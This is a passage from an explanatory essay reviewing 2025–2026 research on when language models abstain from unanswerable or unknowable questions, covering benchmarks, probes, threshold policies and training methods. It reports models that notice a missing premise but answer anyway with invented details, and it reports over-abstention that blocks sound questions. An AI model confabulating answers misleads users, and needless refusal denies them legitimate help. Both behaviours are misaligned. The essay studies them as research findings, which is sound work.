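|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | What will households use instead of the meter in 2090? |
| False premise | Why did the government ban the meter? (It didn't.) |
| The answer may have changed since training | How many meters did the company sell last week? |
| Subjective | Is the meter attractive? |
| Missing details | How much would the meter save this household? (The bills aren't given.) |
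| Unclear intent | Is it compatible? |

Most of the datasets already existed. The researchers made three from mathematics and science tests by deleting everything before the final question in each problem. A model passes if it answers "I don't know", points out the problem with the question or expresses uncertainty. A second language model grades the replies, and its grades matched human grades on 88% of a sample.

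Larger models were barely more reliable at abstaining than smaller ones. The models mostly did well on questions whose answers nobody knows, and were almost perfect on one set of them. They struggled with the other kinds of question, and almost never abstained on medical questions with the patient's details removed.

Surprisingly, two models trained to reason at length before answering scored 24% lower on abstention, on average, than the models they were built from, and they did worse even on mathematics and science. Letting them reason for longer made them more accurate on answerable questions, but their abstention stayed the same or got worse. OpenAI's o1 showed no clear pattern. The reasoning often expressed doubt and then ended in a definite answer, sometimes with invented details. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect the cause is training that rewards definite answers a program can check.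 In one family of models whose developers had released every stage of training, abstention got worse at the stage that used this reward.

Newer models have similar problems. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared seven reasoning models with their ordinary versions and found that the reasoning models were worse at abstaining. They also reasoned for at least as long about unanswerable questions as about answerable ones. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave six models instructions for a robot, each with an image. The models abstained 41% of the time when the object in the instruction was missing, but only 3% of the time when the instruction could have meant several objects. Within the GPT-5.4 family, size made little difference and more reasoning effort reduced abstention.

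The effect of reasoning training on abstention can depend on the prompt, though. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a 14-billion-parameter model on AbstentionBench before and after standard training in mathematics. When the prompt told the model to abstain where necessary, the training lowered its F1 score, which is high only if a model abstains on most unanswerable questions and few others, from 70.2 to 64.7. Without that instruction, the training raised the score from 54.2 to 60.8. Adding an earlier stage, in which the model compared pairs of solutions and judged which reasoning was more trustworthy, improved the F1 score by 5.6 points over the standard training and slightly improved performance in mathematics.

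AbstentionBench's labels don't suit forecasting well. Two of its datasets include questions about future events, which the benchmark labels as ones a model shouldn't answer. But on Prophet Arena, GPT-5 forecast real events about as well as a prediction market, so a model that learned to decline every such question would stop giving useful forecasts. A reply of "60%" might even count as abstaining because it makes the uncertainty clear, so the score can't reliably distinguish a model that gives a probability from one that declines.

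*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) points out that the benchmark sorts questions into only two classes, answerable and unanswerable. If a model abstains on an answerable question because it doesn't know the answer, that counts as a mistake, even if abstaining was honest. To see whether a model has separate signals for unanswerable and uncertain questions, researchers need to examine its wrong answers separately.

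### Confidence and answerability in five models

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested five models of 2 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered 240 or 300 questions from the SelfAware dataset, half of them unanswerable. Wagner sorted the results into right answers, wrong answers to answerable questions, and answers to unanswerable questions.

Wagner measured confidence mainly by the average log-probability a model gave to the words of its answer. The answerability score came from a probe of the model's internal activity after it read the question but before it answered. The table gives the averages for the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, on a standardised scale where 0 is about average.

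| Group | Confidence | Answerability score |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, model right | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Answerable, model wrong | −0.23 | 0.86 |
| Unanswerable | −0.05 | −0.90 |

The model was much less confident when it was wrong than when it was right, but it was about as confident on unanswerable questions as on those it got wrong. The probe's score was nearly the same for right and wrong answers, but far lower for unanswerable questions. The other models showed much the same pattern. The probe's grouping of wrong answers with right ones wasn't just a result of how Wagner had trained it, because a probe trained without any wrong answers still grouped them that way.

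Wagner summarised how well each signal works using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the signal ranks a randomly chosen answerable question above a randomly chosen unanswerable one. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect signal would score 1.

Confidence scored 0.54 to 0.67, with no improvement in larger models, while the probes scored 0.97 to 0.99. The probes' scores are weaker evidence than they appear that the models detect unanswerable questions internally, because a classifier that saw only the words in each question, and used no language model, scored 0.87. SelfAware's unanswerable questions come from different sources than its answerable ones and are often philosophical, so their vocabulary differs, and the probes may have been detecting philosophy much of the time.

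Wagner therefore repeated the test on CREPE, a dataset of questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. About a quarter of these questions rest on a false assumption but are worded much like the others. Each model got 500 questions with a false assumption and 500 without.

| Signal | AUROC on SelfAware | AUROC on CREPE |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the answer | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
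| Asking the model whether it can answer correctly | 0.61–0.88 | 0.54–0.66 |
| Words in the question | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Probe of internal activity | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |

The probes' scores fell by about as much as the word classifier's, which suggests that much of the probes' success on SelfAware came from vocabulary. They still did better than the other signals in the table, so they seem to detect something else too. Part of this carries over between datasets, since probes trained on SelfAware scored 0.65 to 0.70 on CREPE without retraining.

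A score of about 0.7 is useful but fairly weak. Wagner showed this by asking Llama 3.1 8B to point out false premises. With an ordinary prompt, it never did. With a prompt to challenge false assumptions, it challenged 74% of the false premises but also 57% of the sound questions, and in one case wrote that Neosporin is not an antibiotic. When Wagner used the probe to decide which questions got the second prompt, the model challenged 42% of false premises and 14% of sound questions.

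That is a real improvement, but half of the test questions had false premises. If only a quarter did, as on the forum, then out of every 400 questions the model would correctly challenge about 42 and wrongly challenge another 42, so half its objections would be mistaken.

### Two thresholds instead of one

If confidence and answerability are separate, a model can use a threshold for each. Under Wagner's policy, the model answers only when its answerability score and its confidence are both high enough. One subset of the questions is used to set the thresholds, another to check that they keep errors within two limits, and a third to measure how many right answers the model still gives. The limits allowed the model to answer at most 15% of unanswerable questions and to give, rather than withhold, at most half of its wrong answers.

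The final test with Llama 3.1 8B included only 16 right answers. This policy kept 12 of them (75%), while a single threshold on confidence kept 5 (31%). To block enough unanswerable questions, the confidence threshold had to be so strict that it also blocked most of the right answers. A formula that combined the two signals into one score kept 13, but with separate thresholds the AI can tell the investor which one wasn't met, and so whether the problem is her question or its answer.

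The results on CREPE were again much less encouraging. Wagner set a threshold meant to let through at most 15% of questions with false premises. Four of the five models stayed within that limit, but the threshold also blocked at least three quarters of the sound questions. An investor would soon stop using an AI that declined that often.

### Noticing a gap and answering anyway

Sometimes a model notices that a question can't be answered and answers it anyway. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) describes a problem about a 36-minute payphone call. The price drops to 20 cents a minute after the 16th minute, but the problem never gives the initial rate. A reasoning model will often write that the rate is missing, then assume one and calculate a price.

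Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, explicitly identified the problem in nearly 80% of unanswerable questions, but still gave an unsupported answer in 42.7% of those cases.

Li and Gu trained the model to stop doing this by using the payphone problem and a copy of the model itself:

1. They froze a copy of the model and gave it a short instruction to answer if the question is answerable from the given information and otherwise to abstain.
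2. They had the original model attempt the payphone problem 32 times without the instruction.
3. At each word of each attempt, they compared the probabilities that the two models gave to every possible next word.
4. They adjusted the original model to bring its probabilities closer to the copy's.
5. They repeated steps 2 to 4 until they had made ten adjustments.

They measured the difference at each word with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for the original model's probabilities p and the copy's probabilities q is

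D = Σ p × ln(p / q)

Suppose for simplicity that an attempt can continue in only two ways. The original model gives a probability of 0.9 to calculating a price and 0.1 to pointing out the missing rate, while the copy gives 0.3 and 0.7. The difference is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.7), or about 0.79. It would be 0 if the two models gave the same probabilities. Li and Gu averaged this difference over all the words in an attempt, so that long, circular attempts didn't dominate. They never told the model the right answer, or even that the problem was unanswerable.

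They then tested the model on 404 unanswerable and 340 answerable questions in mathematics, history and science.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Right on answerable questions | Abstained on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.0% | 90.6% | 0.0% |
| Original, with the instruction | 74.8% | 90.3% | 0.6% |
| Trained on 1,120 mixed problems | 76.7% | 90.0% | 0.9% |
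| Trained on 672 unanswerable problems | 83.4% | 89.1% | 1.2% |
| Trained on the payphone problem | 86.1% | 87.1% | 3.2% |

Compared with the original model, the one trained on the payphone problem correctly abstained about 158 more times and gave about 12 fewer right answers. That seems a good trade for most users, and it required little training. The model did only slightly better than the one trained on 672 unanswerable problems, and it wrongly abstained more often, so the result doesn't show that one example is generally better than many.

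When Li and Gu restored the sentence with the initial rate and trained on that version, abstention didn't improve, so the training only worked when the information was missing. Training on five short templates with no numbers, about matters such as an unspecified rule or policy, raised abstention to 77% on average, so the examples didn't need to involve mathematics.

Li and Gu conclude that the model could already detect missing premises before training, and that training changed whether it answered anyway. Probes trained on the original model's internal activity separated solvable problems from unsolvable ones with an average AUROC of 0.957, and the same probes scored 0.955 on the trained model. The share of missing premises that the model detected but ignored, however, fell from 42.7% to 15.2% after two adjustments and 4.5% after ten. Giving the original model one short instruction also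 raised abstention from 47.0% to 74.8%, which supports their conclusion because the instruction can't have taught the model to find missing premises.

The method therefore depends on the prompted copy detecting a problem. Li and Gu accept that it won't help where neither the copy nor the model's internal activity shows signs of uncertainty. They also found that longer training gradually made models abstain on very hard science questions that do have answers, because not knowing a fact resembles missing a premise. So the training doesn't fully separate questions that can't be answered from questions whose answers the model doesn't know.

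The learned behavior stayed separate from safety refusals. After training, the model refused slightly more harmful requests (98.4%, up from 93.8%) and still refused no harmless ones.

### Using ranges to decide whether to answer

A model can also decide whether to answer by checking whether several versions of itself agree. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin, 2026) fine-tunes a model in five slightly different ways. The lowest and highest probabilities that the five versions give an answer become that answer's lower and upper probabilities. The model commits to an answer only if that answer's lower probability is above every other answer's upper probability. Otherwise it returns all the answers that this rule can't exclude.

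Suppose the five versions give the rival a probability between 0.5 and 0.7, the recall between 0.2 and 0.35, and the chip supplier between 0.05 and 0.15. The model compares these ranges, so nobody has to choose a confidence threshold. It returns only the rival, because the rival's lowest probability, 0.5, is above the highest for either alternative, 0.35. If the recall's range were 0.2 to 0.55 instead, it would overlap with the rival's, and the model would return both.

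When there is no list of options, the model writes its own candidate answers, and some probability always remains on answers it hasn't written. Manchingal and colleagues call this the unexplored mass and add it to the upper probability of every candidate. Suppose one version gives the rival 0.4, the recall 0.3 and unwritten answers 0.3. The model doesn't commit, because the recall's upper probability is at least 0.6, which exceeds the rival's lower probability of at most 0.4. The unexplored mass works rather like a catch-all that makes the model more cautious without anyone having to say what it contains. But like Dixon's unexpressed mass, it measures the probability of unwritten replies, not the probability of unlisted causes.

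The method worked well when the evidence was obviously bad. On questions about a passage of text, one model committed 47.6% of the time with the right passage and 3.6% of the time with a wrong one. On multiple-choice science questions, replacing the supporting fact only reduced how often the models committed from 87–92% to 65–71%. That may have been reasonable, since their answers stayed accurate. But the answer choices always included the right answer, so the test doesn't show whether the versions would disagree if it were missing.

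There is little reason to expect they would, because all five started from one model and were trained on the same data, so they can all overlook flat fees. Manchingal and colleagues also found that the models committed more often on harmful requests than on harmless ones, because all five versions agreed to refuse. The versions can therefore agree, and so commit, for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

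A language model's probabilities may also reflect how related the words are rather than whether the event is possible. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) compared the probabilities that language models give to paired sentences, one improbable ("the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer") and one impossible ("the car was given a parking ticket by the brake"). In pairs like this, where only the impossible word is related to the rest of the sentence, every model tested gave the higher probability to the impossible sentence at least half the time. Larger models did no better, and more training didn't help.

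The models did much better when the possible event was typical, such as a doctor discovering a cure. Their errors came from judging an event likely because the words describing it are closely associated, which is usually a good guide but fails for unusual events. A model might rank a "safety recall" above "flat monthly fees" only because the recall is closely associated with products being withdrawn and the fees aren't.

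This is only weak evidence about forecasting. In all the impossible sentences, an object did something only a living thing can do, and the models hadn't been trained to answer questions. A current model would presumably answer no if asked directly whether a brake can write a parking ticket. But methods that calculate ranges from word probabilities could inherit the same bias, and averaging or comparing five versions wouldn't remove it if all five shared it.

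### From missing premises to future events

Nearly all of these tests use questions with a flaw that makes them unanswerable, such as the payphone problem with its initial rate deleted or a Reddit question that assumes something false. A careful reader with the right knowledge could find the flaw when the question was asked.

The investor's question also has a false premise, because it assumes that one of three causes will end the meter. But no fact available at the time showed that the premise was false, and the same question would have been answerable if a cheaper rival had ended the meter. A probe run on the question can't distinguish these two outcomes. At most, it could detect that questions of this kind often leave out the real cause, and nobody has trained a probe to do that.

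*Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) comes closer, using questions about the future that nobody can reliably answer. In the main test, Aggarwal asked 12 leading models whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days. A model could give a probability, search the web or decline on the grounds that the outcome is unpredictable. Aggarwal counts declining as correct.

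The models gave a probability 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question, 14.8% when they also saw two past prices, and 54.0% with a full panel of technical market indicators. In a separate experiment on cryptocurrency prices, they gave a probability almost as often when every number on the panel was false (36.8%) as when the panel was real (37.6%). Individual models differed widely from these averages. Some never gave a probability, some almost always did, and the panels affected the Claude models most.

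When prompted to judge first whether the outcome was knowable, the models called it unknowable 90% of the time and then almost always declined to answer. This fits Li and Gu's finding that models can detect a problem without acting on it, and it suggests that the investor should ask whether her question can be answered before asking for an answer.

Aggarwal's standard is open to dispute, however. A model that gives 52% has answered, but its answer is nearly the same as the 50% that someone like Scott Alexander would recommend. Only 7.5% of replies with the full panel were at least 15 points away from 50%. But the probabilities the models gave had an average Brier score of 0.281, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. So the models should not have relied on the panel, but it's less clear that they should have declined to give a number.

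The questions are also unpredictable but still within the model. A price either rises or it doesn't, so the list of outcomes is complete, and history gives good reason to assign each a probability near 0.5. With the meter, the list is incomplete and there is no such history.

This difference matters for training. Aggarwal trained a small, 3-billion-parameter model on 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. The model then gave no probability for any of the original share-price questions, and instead declined or asked to search. It hadn't simply learned to decline anything about the future, since it never declined questions such as whether an alarm set for 25 minutes from now will ring before the hour. It also always declined questions such as whether a die that has been rolled and covered shows at least 6.

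But the covered die has a probability of exactly 1/6. A model trained this way learns to decline when the list of outcomes is complete and the probabilities are known, which is when a number is easiest to defend. It isn't trained to spot an incomplete list. The training also held up poorly when the required format left no room for reasoning. The model then often failed to decline unknowable questions, usually asking to search instead, and got many more answerable ones wrong.

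Forecasting benchmarks don't fill the gap, because most don't accept declining as an answer. The Prophet Arena prompt reported by Yang and colleagues requires a probability for "each and only" the listed outcomes. The prompt in *AlphaBet* (2026) instructs the model to commit to numbers and warns that "reflexive hedging" will count against it. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) treats a reply without usable probabilities as an equal probability for every listed outcome, so a model that declined the investor's question would score as if it had given each cause 1/3. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained models on yes-or-no questions and left out any that couldn't be settled unambiguously.

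Old forecasts that listed possible causes could show how often such lists fail and provide a better test of models. Researchers would ask models that hadn't seen the outcomes whether each list was good enough to support a forecast. They could also train a probe on some industries and test it on others, with a word classifier as the baseline. Even a perfect judge of the evidence would make mistakes, because a poor list sometimes includes the real cause. But if the models' judgements or the probe's scores still separated good lists from bad ones in unfamiliar industries, that would be much better evidence that an AI can learn when to decline than any result from tests that delete a premise.
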